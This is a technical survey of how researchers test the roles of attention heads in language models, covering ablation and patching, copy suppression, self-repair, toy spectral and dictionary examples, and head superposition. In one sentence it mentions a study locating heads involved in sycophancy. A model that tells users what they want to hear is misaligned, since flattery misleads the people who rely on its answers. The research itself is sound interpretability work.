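Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used denoising on problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". Changing B to True changes the answer from True to False. They restored clean activations at one layer and one token at a time. The token that mattered most was the value of the changed fact in the early layers, the end of the expression in the middle layers, and the end of the query in the late layers.

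When Chen and colleagues put the expression before the facts, patching the expression's tokens had no effect, because the two prompts were identical up to that point and there was nothing to transfer. A null result from patching may therefore mean only that the prompts do not differ in anything the component handles. Chen and colleagues also kept only the pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly (38.4% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), so their account does not cover failed reasoning.

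*Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues used to trace their circuit, narrows the intervention further by replacing the output along only one route through the model.

| Intervention | Claim about a role that it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The behaviour depends on the component's output | Whether the model needs the information or only a constant |
| Mean ablation | The behaviour depends on how the output varies across the reference inputs | Which part of the variation matters |
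| Noising | The behaviour needs what differs between the two prompts | Whether other components carry copies |
| Denoising | The component's output can restore the answer by itself | Whether the intact model relies on it |
| Path patching | The information reaches the answer by a particular route | What the output does along other routes |

### Importance without a function

Ablating a whole head measures only how much worse the model gets at each behaviour. A large drop is good evidence that the head matters, but it doesn't identify the head's function, because many different functions could produce the same drop. If removing a head makes the model choose "John" over "Mary", the head may copy names, mark the repeated name or pass on a position that another head uses. Whole-head ablation also can't separate multiple roles of one head, such as L12H0's roles in sequences and acronyms.

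A small drop after removing a component is even harder to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that common criteria for a good explanation assume that removing component A has the same effect whether or not component B is present. This assumption fails when two heads perform the same role, because the importance of each depends on whether the other is present.

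### Keeping only what the description predicts

A stricter test removes everything a head does except what its description predicts, then measures how much of the head's effect remains. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on head 10.7 (L10H7 in the paper) of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit.

McDougall and colleagues proposed a role for L10H7 that applies to all text, which they call *copy suppression*. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 attends back to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and L10H7 reduces that prediction, which makes "war" more likely. Copy suppression covers both the negative name movers and the "anti-induction" heads that other researchers had reported, two labels that came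 from narrow tasks.

The behavioural evidence came from the 5% of predictions in ordinary web text that L10H7 affected most. These predictions accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model, and 80% of a sample of them met the definition of copy suppression.

The weights also supported the description. When the head attends to a token, its OV matrix should lower that token's score. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the token was among the ten whose scores fell most. To test the QK matrix, McDougall and colleagues used the direction that predicts a token as the query and compared it with every token the head might attend to. The predicted token itself was the best match in 95.7% of cases. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head might just have been matching similar vectors. The researchers repeated the calculation with ordinary token representations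 as the queries and got a clearly different result, which counts against that explanation.

They then restricted the head's output in two ways:

- For each token the head attends to, they kept only the part of the output along that token's own prediction direction, and only if it lowered the score.
- They kept contributions only from the 5% of tokens in the text that the earlier layers predicted most strongly, and replaced the others with averages.

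Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the restricted head, and let $D_{\text{removed}}$ be the same quantity when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect on the output. The share of the effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect when the test restricted both what the head writes and where it attends. Restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1% of the effect, and restricting only where it attends preserved 95.2%. Among the 1% of predictions where removing the head did the most damage, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect with both restrictions applied.

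The 76.9% is a share of KL divergence, which for small changes grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. The remaining 23.1% therefore corresponds to a change in the logits about $\sqrt{0.231} \approx 0.48$ times as large as the one caused by removing the head. Nearly half of the head's effect on the logits may still lack a description. The figure also covers only the direct route to the output, though McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's effect on prediction error takes this route.

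The test is also stricter about what the head writes than about when it acts. The restricted head still uses its own attention pattern among the permitted tokens, so the description doesn't have to predict how strongly the head attends to any of them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when or how much copy suppression occurs. In their forum post *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they name their limited understanding of the head's query input as the main limitation. When they restricted the query to the directions of predicted tokens, less of the effect survived.

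L10H7 is still one of the best-supported cases of a head with one main role, because the test covered text like GPT-2's training data and not just one task. To run the same test on another head, researchers need a description of its role precise enough to specify which parts of the output to keep.

### Eight reasoning functions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Studies of whole models usually apply weaker tests to many heads. *Cognitive Mirrors* applied its classifier to eight functions, from retrieval to decision-making. It used 3,402 short questions and took the heads' outputs on five important words of each answer. It scored each head by multiplying the head's output by the gradient of the classifier's prediction, which estimates how much the classifier relied on that head.

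Fewer than 7% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (at most 71) scored above 0.001. The score measures what a classifier can read from a head, but the language model might not use that information.

The number of heads counted for each function also depends on the cut-off. Inference had the smallest share of high-scoring heads, at 3.42%. But when the study instead counted every head before the bend in the curve of ranked scores, inference had 139 heads and mathematical calculation had 59. About half of those 139 must have scored below 0.001.

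The study tested causation by masking the selected heads, which means multiplying their outputs by a factor close to zero. For comparison, it masked the same number of random heads, and it counted how many answers stayed similar to the model's original ones in each case.

| Function | Answers unchanged, random heads masked | Answers unchanged, selected heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 84.7% | 8.2% |
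| Knowledge recall | 83.8% | 38.4% |
| Semantic understanding | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Mathematical calculation | 83.1% | 66.2% |
| Inference | 70.2% | 52.6% |
| Logical reasoning | 54.7% | 4.7% |
| Decision-making | 90.9% | 4.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, most of all for retrieval. The decision-making result is less certain than it looks, because the percentages are all multiples of 1/22, which means the test probably had only 22 questions. Other models had exceptions. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, masking random heads changed more mathematical answers than masking the mathematics heads did, leaving 69.7% unchanged compared with 80.1%.

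The study also tested whether each group of heads serves its own function by masking retrieval heads during recall questions and recall heads during retrieval questions. In Qwen3-8B the groups separated well. Masking the recall heads left 30.3% of recall answers unchanged, while masking the retrieval heads left 57.6% unchanged, about the same as masking random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking the retrieval heads disrupted recall slightly more than masking the recall heads did, leaving 33.3% of answers unchanged compared with 38.4%. By a finer measure of answer quality, masking the recall heads did more damage. Even so, the Llama "retrieval heads" do something that recall also needs and that the label "retrieval" doesn't cover.

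The low-scoring heads still appear to affect the model's answers. Masking random heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed 45% of the answers to logical questions. In Qwen3-8B it changed about 80% of them, slightly more than masking the heads selected for logic. Most heads are therefore unassigned only in the sense that this classifier found no strong link between them and these eight functions. They may handle grammar, formatting or other work that every answer requires, or they may share the eight functions so widely that no single head scores highly. *Cognitive Mirrors* also assumes that each head has one function, but acknowledges that real heads may have several or that their function may change with context.

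### Labels under changed inputs

Researchers can also test a label by changing the inputs, and the mildest change is to draw new examples of the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this for 1,088 heads across five Pythia models, using fresh random words each time. Labels agreed for 77–87% of heads, so up to 23% changed label even though the task was the same.

This instability does not necessarily mean that the heads changed roles. The study assigned labels from attention patterns alone, without ablation. For example, a head that put more than 0.20 of its attention on the previous token could count as a previous-token head if no other pattern came close. A head near a threshold can therefore change label after a very small change in attention. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7–35% of the labels.

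A head's label also depends on how the role is defined. In the standard induction pattern, a head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token *after* it, which is the one to copy. Only 100 of the 1,088 heads did this. The study instead gave its main induction label to heads that attend to the earlier occurrence itself. Switching between the two definitions changed the labels of about 13% of heads.

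*Start Making Sense(s)* tested ambiguous words in Pythia-14M and found that one head in layer 3 gave an average of 0.76 of its attention to the clue that settles a word's meaning, such as "marinated" in "marinated lamb". But the clue always comes immediately before the ambiguous word in these sentences, so a head that attends to the previous token would score just as high.

The study therefore compared attention to the clue with attention to previous tokens in general, put "kind of" between the clue and the ambiguous word, and used clues of a different part of speech, such as the verb in "He polished the case" and "He filed the case". Several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still attended to the clue, but those in the smaller model did not. The smaller model was also much worse at the task, so it may have no head with the general role. It explained 15% of the variation in people's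 judgments of meaning, compared with 52% for the larger one.

Other heads help with more relations than a narrow label suggests. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* separates three things a head's function can mean. The head may attend to a relation between words, which the study measures by average attention. The model may need that attention, which the study tests by forcing it down to 1%. Or the model may do better with more of it, which the study tests by forcing it up to 99%.

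The study found its "general-purpose" heads by the last of these measures, which forces attention to 99%. This shows what a head can do when researchers control where it attends, but not that it plays that role in normal use. Heads' average attention to a relation was also a poor guide to their effect on accuracy.

The search can also miss heads. Testing every combination of head and relation would take thousands of runs, so the study used gradients to rank the combinations and tested only the top ones. Depending on the model and task, these rankings had an average precision of 0.45 to 0.68 (1 is perfect) at identifying combinations that improved accuracy.

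### Self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, other parts of the model often make up for some of the loss. This *self-repair* can make a component seem to contribute nothing when it does contribute. Because of self-repair, ablating all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

Copy suppression accounts for part of this self-repair. In the intact model, the name movers raise the score for "Mary" and the negative heads then lower it. Without the name movers, the negative heads have much less to suppress, so they lower the score less and it recovers. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after the ablation and attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout during training made the model develop backups, but copy suppression also appears in models trained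 without dropout.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair on the same task across model sizes. Let $D$ be the direct contribution that the ablated heads made to the logit difference. The harm that reaches the output is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $R$ is the recovery from weaker copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in what all the other heads and MLP layers contribute, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest name-copying heads set off 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, other components 0.51, and normalisation the remaining 0.14.

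To compare models fairly, Gupta and colleagues adjusted for the number of heads removed, so that the direct loss was always 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M recovered about 0.55 logits, ending up slightly better than before. From the output alone, the ablated heads would seem useless or even harmful. Pythia-12B still had a net loss of about 0.38 logits. The main difference was the amount of suppression in the intact models, about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger, so the larger model had less suppression to release.

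*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) seems to contradict this. It ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models and measured how much of the benefit from repeated text disappeared. The loss ranged from 3.6% to 63.7%, and two of the larger models, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, lost only 4.7% and 3.6%. But removing five heads is a smaller intervention in a model that has hundreds of them. These models may also have many induction heads that are always active, which would be redundancy rather than a response to damage. Gupta and colleagues avoid this confusion by holding the size of the direct loss constant, though they studied a different task.

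Self-repair can also change with further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) estimates self-repair from the gap between a head's direct effect and the change in the output when the head is removed. After fine-tuning on the indirect-object task, self-repair for name mover head 9.9 increased. Ablating this head would therefore understate its contribution more after fine-tuning than before.

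Researchers can check for hidden contributions by measuring a head's direct effect separately, as both studies do. They can also prevent the repair, as Gupta and colleagues did by holding selected responding heads at their normal outputs during the ablation. They found that these heads' responses had been preserving the answer in models of every size tested.

What the responding components are doing *before* the ablation is in dispute. The word "backup" suggests a part that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that nothing switches on. In their experiments on true and false statements, they varied the dose applied to one or two neurons that carry about half of the model's verdict, and measured how much each later component supported the verdict. Between doses of 1 and −1, this support was close to a straight line:

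$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a *counterweight*, which gives more support as the original signal gets weaker. If $c = 0.4$ and $\gamma = -0.4$, the component contributes nothing in the intact model, where the dose is 1, and 0.4 when the dose is 0. Someone who compared only these two cases might conclude that removing the signal had switched the component on, although it followed the same rule in both.

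Of the 81 neurons and other weight directions that the intervention could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

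If this is right, "backup name mover" describes how a head behaves at one dose, and a description of its role should include how its output varies with the name movers' signal. The evidence is strongest for gradual responses to small changes. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1, and zero ablation often gives doses outside the range where the rule holds. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu chose their 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different among components without such readable outputs.

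## When the three tests disagree about the same head

Nobody has a definitive list of what a real attention head does, so when two tests disagree about a head, it is hard to tell which test is wrong. Telling is easier with a head small enough to work through by hand, because you know its functions from the start and can trace each disagreement to its cause.

### A head with two known functions

Suppose that the residual stream has only two dimensions. A token that contains a name is the vector $(1, 0)$, a token that contains a date is $(0, 1)$, and a token that contains both is $(1, 1)$. The head's OV matrix is

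$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The head has two functions. It writes $(1, 0)$ when it attends to a name and $(0.6, 0.8)$ when it attends to a date. Both outputs have length one, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees, so they overlap as features in superposition do.

**The spectral test.** Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into two rank-one pieces:

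$$M \approx 1.26 \begin{pmatrix} 0.89 \\ 0.45 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix} + 0.63 \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 \\ -0.89 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \end{pmatrix}$$

The larger piece reads the sum of the name and date signals, and the smaller piece reads their difference, so each responds to names and dates with equal strength. Neither matches a single function, and a researcher labeling them would call both polysemantic.

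The mismatch arises because singular directions have to be perpendicular and the head's two outputs are not. Making the outputs more nearly perpendicular would not help. If their dot product is $c$, the singular values are $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$, and the two read directions are equal mixtures for every nonzero $c$. At $c = 0$ the singular values are equal, so the directions are undetermined. Making one function stronger than the other would reduce the mixing. If the name function were three times as strong, the piece with the larger singular value would read a direction only 12 degrees from a pure name.

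The causal test removes the sum direction by setting its singular value to zero. A name then produces $(0.2, -0.4)$ and a date produces $(-0.2, 0.4)$. Measured along its own original direction, each function's output falls from 1 to 0.2. Removing the difference direction instead lowers each output only to 0.8. A researcher might conclude that the head has one main role, which both kinds of token share.

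That conclusion depends on what the researcher measures. Removing the difference direction makes the head output $(0.8, 0.4)$ for both names and dates, so no later component could use that output to tell them apart. Removing the sum direction instead leaves the difference between the two outputs unchanged. The difference direction, which looked minor, therefore carries all the information about which kind of token the head attended to.

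The conclusion also depends on the replacement value. If the head attends to a name in half the prompts and a date in the other half, the value along the sum direction is 0.71 in both cases, so replacing it with its average changes nothing. Mean ablation therefore makes this direction look useless, even though zero ablation makes it look essential.

A causal test could separate the two functions by setting the first column of $M$ to zero, which stops the name function and leaves the date function intact. But a researcher would already have to know what the functions were to choose that column.

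**The dictionary test.** Suppose most tokens contain neither a name nor a date, so the head usually writes nothing and the sparse autoencoder does not need its constant term. If names and dates occur on different tokens, the autoencoder can recover both functions, with one feature along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0.6, 0.8)$. No other exact reconstruction has a lower sparsity penalty. Feature directions have length one, so the feature strengths that reconstruct an output of length one must sum to at least 1. They sum to exactly 1 only when the active feature points the same way as the output.

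If names and dates always occur together, the head writes $(1.6, 0.8)$ whenever it writes anything. A single feature along this vector incurs a penalty equal to the vector's length, 1.79, while separate features for names and dates would incur a penalty of 2, so the penalty favours the single feature. Its direction is $(0.89, 0.45)$, the same one that the sum direction writes.

Features that tend to occur together don't necessarily merge. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from two perpendicular features. The second was present 20% of the time when the first was present and 10% of the time otherwise. An autoencoder with room for two features learned both correctly. An autoencoder with room for only one mixed some of the second feature into the first when the sparsity penalty was weak, but learned the first cleanly when the penalty was strong. When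 the second feature occurred *only* alongside the first, a stronger penalty no longer prevented the mixing.

Real dictionaries probably have too few entries for the features they need to represent. Chanin and colleagues tested this by adding 64 entries to trained autoencoders and continuing the training. If the old entries contained parts of missing features, they should move along the new entries' directions as those parts separate out. In Gemma-2-2B, the old entries moved further along these directions than along random ones at every dictionary size tested, from 128 to 65,536 entries, though much less in the larger dictionaries.

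### What each test can miss

The head is the same in all these calculations. The verdicts differ because the tests divide it into different units and make different assumptions.

| Test | Unit | Assumption | What it cannot see | What "no role" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | A singular direction of one weight matrix | Functions use perpendicular directions | Functions that overlap, and which inputs really occur | No singular direction fits a single description |
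| Dictionary | A learned feature | Only a few features are active at once, in varying combinations | Functions that always occur together, and anything the reconstruction leaves out | The head's features do not fit one description |
| Causal | Whatever the researcher removes | The replacement value is a fair stand-in for "no information" | Copies elsewhere in the model, and the content of what was removed | Removal has no distinctive effect on the behaviours measured |

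The spectral limit is the most general of the three, because superposition predicts overlapping features. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) states that SVD cannot identify mechanisms in superposition, and that it works on one layer at a time while a mechanism may span several. Franco and colleagues found that when a toy head had more features to handle than dimensions, some of the features overlapped inside it, although most singular directions still matched a feature.

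A single rank-one piece can also contain several functions, even when a method learns the pieces instead of using singular directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a toy network in which 64 separate circuits fall into eight groups, and the circuits in each group add up to a single rank-one matrix. A training objective that only rewards using few pieces at a time would not favor splitting these eight matrices further, so each would serve many unrelated circuits.

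*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why an analysis may not yield a single explanation. For probes and sparse autoencoders, the main problem is *underspecification*, where many explanations fit the recorded activations equally well. The paper recommends restricting which explanations are permitted. For ablation, the main problem is *overdetermination*, where several routes through the network are each enough to produce the behaviour. Here the paper recommends more targeted interventions.

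The small head shows why the remedies differ. If names and dates always occur together, a larger dictionary cannot separate them, but a researcher could give the head a name alone and see what it writes. The one-role and two-role descriptions make the same predictions on the original inputs, so "one role" is correct for those inputs but fails when an input contains only a name.

### Two methods on the same real head

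*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares heads' OV matrices with their effects on the output of Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt stated a falsehood and then repeated the sentence without its last word, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The researchers measured how much each head's output favoured the false answer over the true one. They sorted the results by topic and read off the words that the singular directions of the OV matrix represent.

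- In head 18 of layer 20, the two methods agree. The head favours the true answer on questions about locations and languages, and its singular directions represent words about locations and languages.
- Head 7 of layer 21 matters mainly on questions about organisations, but its directions represent food, clothing and hobbies. The match is poor, though the head's effect is also much weaker.
- Head 5 of layer 24 favours the false answer for locations and the true answer for languages. Its average effect over all prompts is only 0.03 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.78.

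The last head appears to have no effect if one looks only at the average. Its singular directions represent geographical words, so the spectral test does find a subject for it. But the words don't show which answer the head will favour, because a singular direction adds or subtracts its output depending on the sign of what it reads. The comparison is informal, since Campregher and colleagues judged by eye how well the words matched the topics. They also measured each head's direct contribution to the logits, which is not the same as the effect of removing the head.

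*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) provides the most thorough comparison, covering three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and short questions about arithmetic, comparison, digits, dates and clock times. One case is head 0 in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the leading head in a group of five that matters for adding and subtracting times.

The head passed three tests. Ablating the group lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the head's output. Restoring the head's normal output repaired 82% of the damage at the question's tokens but only 6% at the answer's tokens. A researcher might reasonably conclude that the head passes information to the rest of the model about which operation to perform.

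Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, as it should if the output carried the instruction to add. But copying from a question that asked for the *same* operation as the target raised the corresponding score by 1.338. The head seems to carry a lot of general context from the question, and the experiment gives no evidence that it carries a specific instruction to add.

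Across the three models, Quirke reports transfer tests on eight heads or groups of heads that had passed the first three tests, and all eight failed. In some cases the copied output had almost no effect, and in others the controls changed the answer as much as the copied output did.

A spectral result from the same study has a similar gap. In layer 14, several singular directions of head 15's activations carry ordering information for numbers, letters, dates and times. Adding that information back at a later layer raised the log-probability of the intended answer by 0.222, but did not change the top answer, even when the model was nearly undecided. Controls that shared the same answer produced about the same shift. Ordering can be read from these directions, but the experiment gives little reason to think that they select the operation.

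The failed transfers don't show that these heads have no role, because the method may be too weak to detect one. The same general method could insert a known task vector into a prompt that left the task open, raising the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. But that vector could not override a prompt that explicitly specified the opposite task, and Quirke's transfer tests required this kind of override.

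In other studies, different methods picked out different heads to examine. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by how much patching their outputs changed the answer, and separately by how consistently they represented a concept across question formats. The top 20 heads in the two rankings barely overlapped. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), found a head that mattered under ablation but that attention measures had missed.

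### Disagreement within one test

Two experiments with the same name can also measure different things. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared two ways of zeroing a head in GPT-2 small. One zeroes the head's coordinates before the layer's output matrix combines the heads, which removes that head. The other, used in existing code that Huang audited, zeroes the same coordinates after that step, when each one already mixes contributions from all 12 heads.

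On a task where the model had to repeat a list of words, the two versions' results for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Anyone who compared the faulty version with a spectral test would have found a disagreement that had nothing to do with the heads.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a procedure for handling disagreements between methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. The same steps apply to heads. Researchers first check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same units. They then compare the baselines that the methods use in place of a missing part, and estimate each method's numerical error. They should report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

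By this standard, the three tests of the small head do not contradict each other, because zero and mean ablation use different baselines, and the spectral and dictionary tests use different units. Each result is arithmetically correct, but none supports an unqualified claim about how many roles the head has.

### Agreement between tests that share data

If names and dates always occur together, all three tests of the small head identify the same single direction. The dictionary learns one feature along $(0.89, 0.45)$. SVD gives that direction the largest singular value, and the other singular direction is never active on these inputs, so removing the main direction removes the head's whole output. Further testing on the same inputs would not reveal the second function, and a researcher could mistakenly present these results as three lines of evidence for one role.

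Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when the tests are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each test passes 90% of the heads that have a single role and 20% of those that do not. One pass then multiplies the odds of a single role by 4.5. Two passes multiply the odds by about 20 if the tests make their mistakes independently. If the same quirk of the prompts causes both tests' mistakes, the second pass adds no evidence.

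Tests can also overlap in logic. Quirke's repair test puts back the output that the ablation test removed, so restoring it at every token would undo the damage completely, whatever the head does. The tokens at which the repair works show when the model depends on the head, but not what the head contributes. Passing both tests is therefore weaker evidence of a particular role than passing two independent tests would be.

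Huang split one dataset in half, chose the important heads on one half and measured them on the other. The two rankings of all 144 heads had a correlation of 0.974, which is good evidence that the ranking was not an accident of the sample. But both halves came from the same template, so the result gives little evidence about other inputs, or even other kinds of copying. Neither of GPT-2's known layer-5 induction heads was among the five most important heads, and four of the five were in the first two layers. Damage to such early heads could disrupt many tasks.

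Kissane and colleagues wrote new datasets to check the two behaviours that an autoencoder had suggested for head 10.2. An error in the autoencoder could have led them to test the wrong behaviours, but it couldn't have produced the ablation results. Ahmad and colleagues' spectral dissection of head 9.6 is less independent of the earlier "name mover" label, because both came from studies that used sentences from the indirect-object task. Their agreement supports the label for those sentences but is weak evidence that the head does nothing else.

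### When to call a component unassigned

Given these limits, researchers should call a component unassigned only relative to a specific test, unit and set of inputs, and only after they have run a random control. The claim "Head 5 has no single role" becomes testable when researchers restate it as "For this dictionary and this text, the ten features in which head 5 has the largest share do not fit one description" and report how heads with random weights do on the same test.

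The right control depends on the test:

- For a spectral test, researchers can rotate the singular directions at random while keeping the singular values. Franco and colleagues did this in Pythia-160M for heads in the indirect-object circuit. In the trained model, between one and four singular directions were typically enough to account for a head's attention to a token. The concentration on a few directions disappeared after the rotation, so it was not simply a result of a few large singular values.
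- For a dictionary test, the control is the same analysis of a network with random weights.
- For an ablation, it is the removal of other heads, preferably from the same layers.

Huang's study shows why the last of these is useful. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 per head, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers, so the selected heads clearly matter to copying. Huang then tested whether they matter *more* to copying than to arithmetic. The difference was not clearly larger than for random heads ($p = 0.078$), and it was weaker still in a larger repeat of the experiment ($p = 0.274$). The copying results alone could easily have led a reader to label them copying heads.

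Such controls need not take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random draws are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. Many of the controls it recommends, such as random rotations, require no retraining.

But a random control can't rule out a false negative. When a test finds no role, researchers also need evidence that it would have detected one if it existed. Quirke's known task vector provided this check, and it failed against explicit instructions, so researchers should be cautious about the failed transfers. Toy heads with planted functions can provide the same check for the other tests.

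The small head would show a flaw in the spectral test. Its singular read directions are each 45 degrees from both functions, the farthest a direction in the plane can be from the nearer one. A random direction would be 22.5 degrees from the nearer function on average. When singular directions match the functions worse than random ones do, they are probably the wrong unit of analysis, and failing to label them is no reason to call the head unassigned.

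## Computations shared among several attention heads

An attention head can be the wrong unit of explanation, as can a singular direction. If several heads carry out a computation together, testing one of them will reveal only part of it, and that part may not fit any short description.

### Sharing and superposition

In the simplest kind of sharing, many heads each push a prediction slightly in the same direction. In one example from *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), a distracting context shifts a model's prediction from "crew" towards "council", and setting the outputs of 80 heads to zero reverses the shift. The paper also groups heads by how generally they mattered. The groups' effects roughly added up, and allowing for interactions between them improved the fit very little. A researcher could therefore describe what such heads do as a group, even if none of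 them has a role of its own.

A stronger hypothesis, *attention head superposition*, is that a layer carries out more computations than it has heads by spreading each computation over several heads and using each head for several computations. Each head's attention pattern would then blend several computations, and reading it as a single one would be misleading. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun, Clive-Griffin and colleagues, reserves the term for this case and notes that heads may share computations without superposition.

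### A doubtful toy example

The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic proposed the hypothesis in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. They trained one-layer transformers on random tokens with a few planted rules called skip-trigrams. One rule might be that if 0 has appeared earlier and the current token is 1, the next token is 4. Another might be that if 0 has appeared earlier and the current token is 2, the next token is 5.

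These two rules conflict within a single head. The OV matrix acts only on the attended token, so a head that attends to 0 writes the same vector whether the current token is 1 or 2, and would promote both 4 and 5. When there were more conflicting rules than heads, the trained models encoded each rule across at least two heads, which the team called superposition.

Two months later, in *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), they reported that two heads can handle a large number of these rules without error:

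- The first head always attends to the current token and promotes its completion, which is 4 for token 1 and 5 for token 2.
- The second head attends to 0 if it has appeared, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output.

Together, the two heads promote the right completion only when 0 has appeared. Each head has a short description, and neither needs a separate mechanism for each rule. In models trained on the task, the split is less clean, since each head tends to implement some of the skip-trigrams. Even so, Anthropic was no longer certain that "superposition" was the best description.

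A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a forum post inspired by this work, blamed the mistake on treating one-layer attention models as sets of skip-trigrams. The two-head solution implements a hundred skip-trigrams, which look like a hundred computations, as one conditional rule. Any claim that a layer has more computations than heads therefore depends on how researchers count computations, which is again the problem of grain.

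Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a different toy model with a clearer result. The task was to reproduce the combined output of five attention heads using only two. If original head $i$ has attention pattern $A_i$ and OV matrix $W_i$, each new head uses a learned mixture of the five patterns and the same mixture of the five matrices. Let $m_i$ be the pair of weights that original head $i$ receives in the two new heads, and let $x$ hold the residual stream vectors, one per row. The two new heads together then write

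$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\; A_i\, x\, W_j^{T}$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the original heads. The other terms are interference, in which information meant for head $j$ moves along the attention of head $i$. Five vectors in two dimensions cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so some interference is unavoidable, as it is for features in superposition.

When the attention patterns and OV matrices were sparse, the five weight vectors formed a geometric arrangement much like those in earlier models of feature superposition. When the OV matrices were dense, superposition usually disappeared. This is good evidence that heads can be in superposition under favourable conditions. However, the model was given the five attention patterns and only had to mix them, whereas a real head has to compute its own pattern with a softmax.

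### Evidence from trained language models

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for shared computations in an 18-layer language model. They trained a second network with 100,000 features to imitate one of its layers. Each feature reads one direction from earlier tokens, moves it along a weighted combination of the layer's attention patterns, and writes one direction.

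For comparison, the researchers trained a version in which every feature had to use a single head. At the same reconstruction error, it usually needed two to four times as many active features, and more of its features attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They present the work as preliminary and call this a "moderate update" towards superposition.

Some of the unrestricted features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Attention shares are never negative, so this takes at least two heads, one of which subtracts what the other adds. A researcher who studied either head separately would miss the comparison between the two tokens. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what these features are for.

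The experiment is better evidence of sharing than of superposition. A single copying rule can account for many features, and several of the induction features had almost identical weights on the heads.

Heads in different layers may also share computations. Jermyn and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the heads of layers 4 and 10 together, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They regard this as significant evidence that the two layers represent things jointly. But the number of active features would also halve if the layers carried copies of the same information, since one joint feature could replace each pair of copies.

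There is also a theoretical reason to expect one head to take part in many computations. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, treats an attention layer as a store of relations, each of which says that one token should attend to another. In the simplified model, storing $m'$ relations among $m$ tokens requires a total key width (the number of heads times the width of each) that grows roughly as

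$$\frac{m' \log m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. When the tokens outnumber the stream's dimensions, their vectors overlap, and the relations stored in one head interfere with each other. Splitting the same total width into more, narrower heads reduces the interference, even if every token has only one other token to attend to.

Adler's constructions support only half of the superposition hypothesis. They show why one head might have many roles, but they don't explain why several heads would share a role, since each relation needs just one head. The paper does suggest that copying important relations across several heads could reduce noise, which would be redundancy.

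### Learning the pieces of a weight matrix

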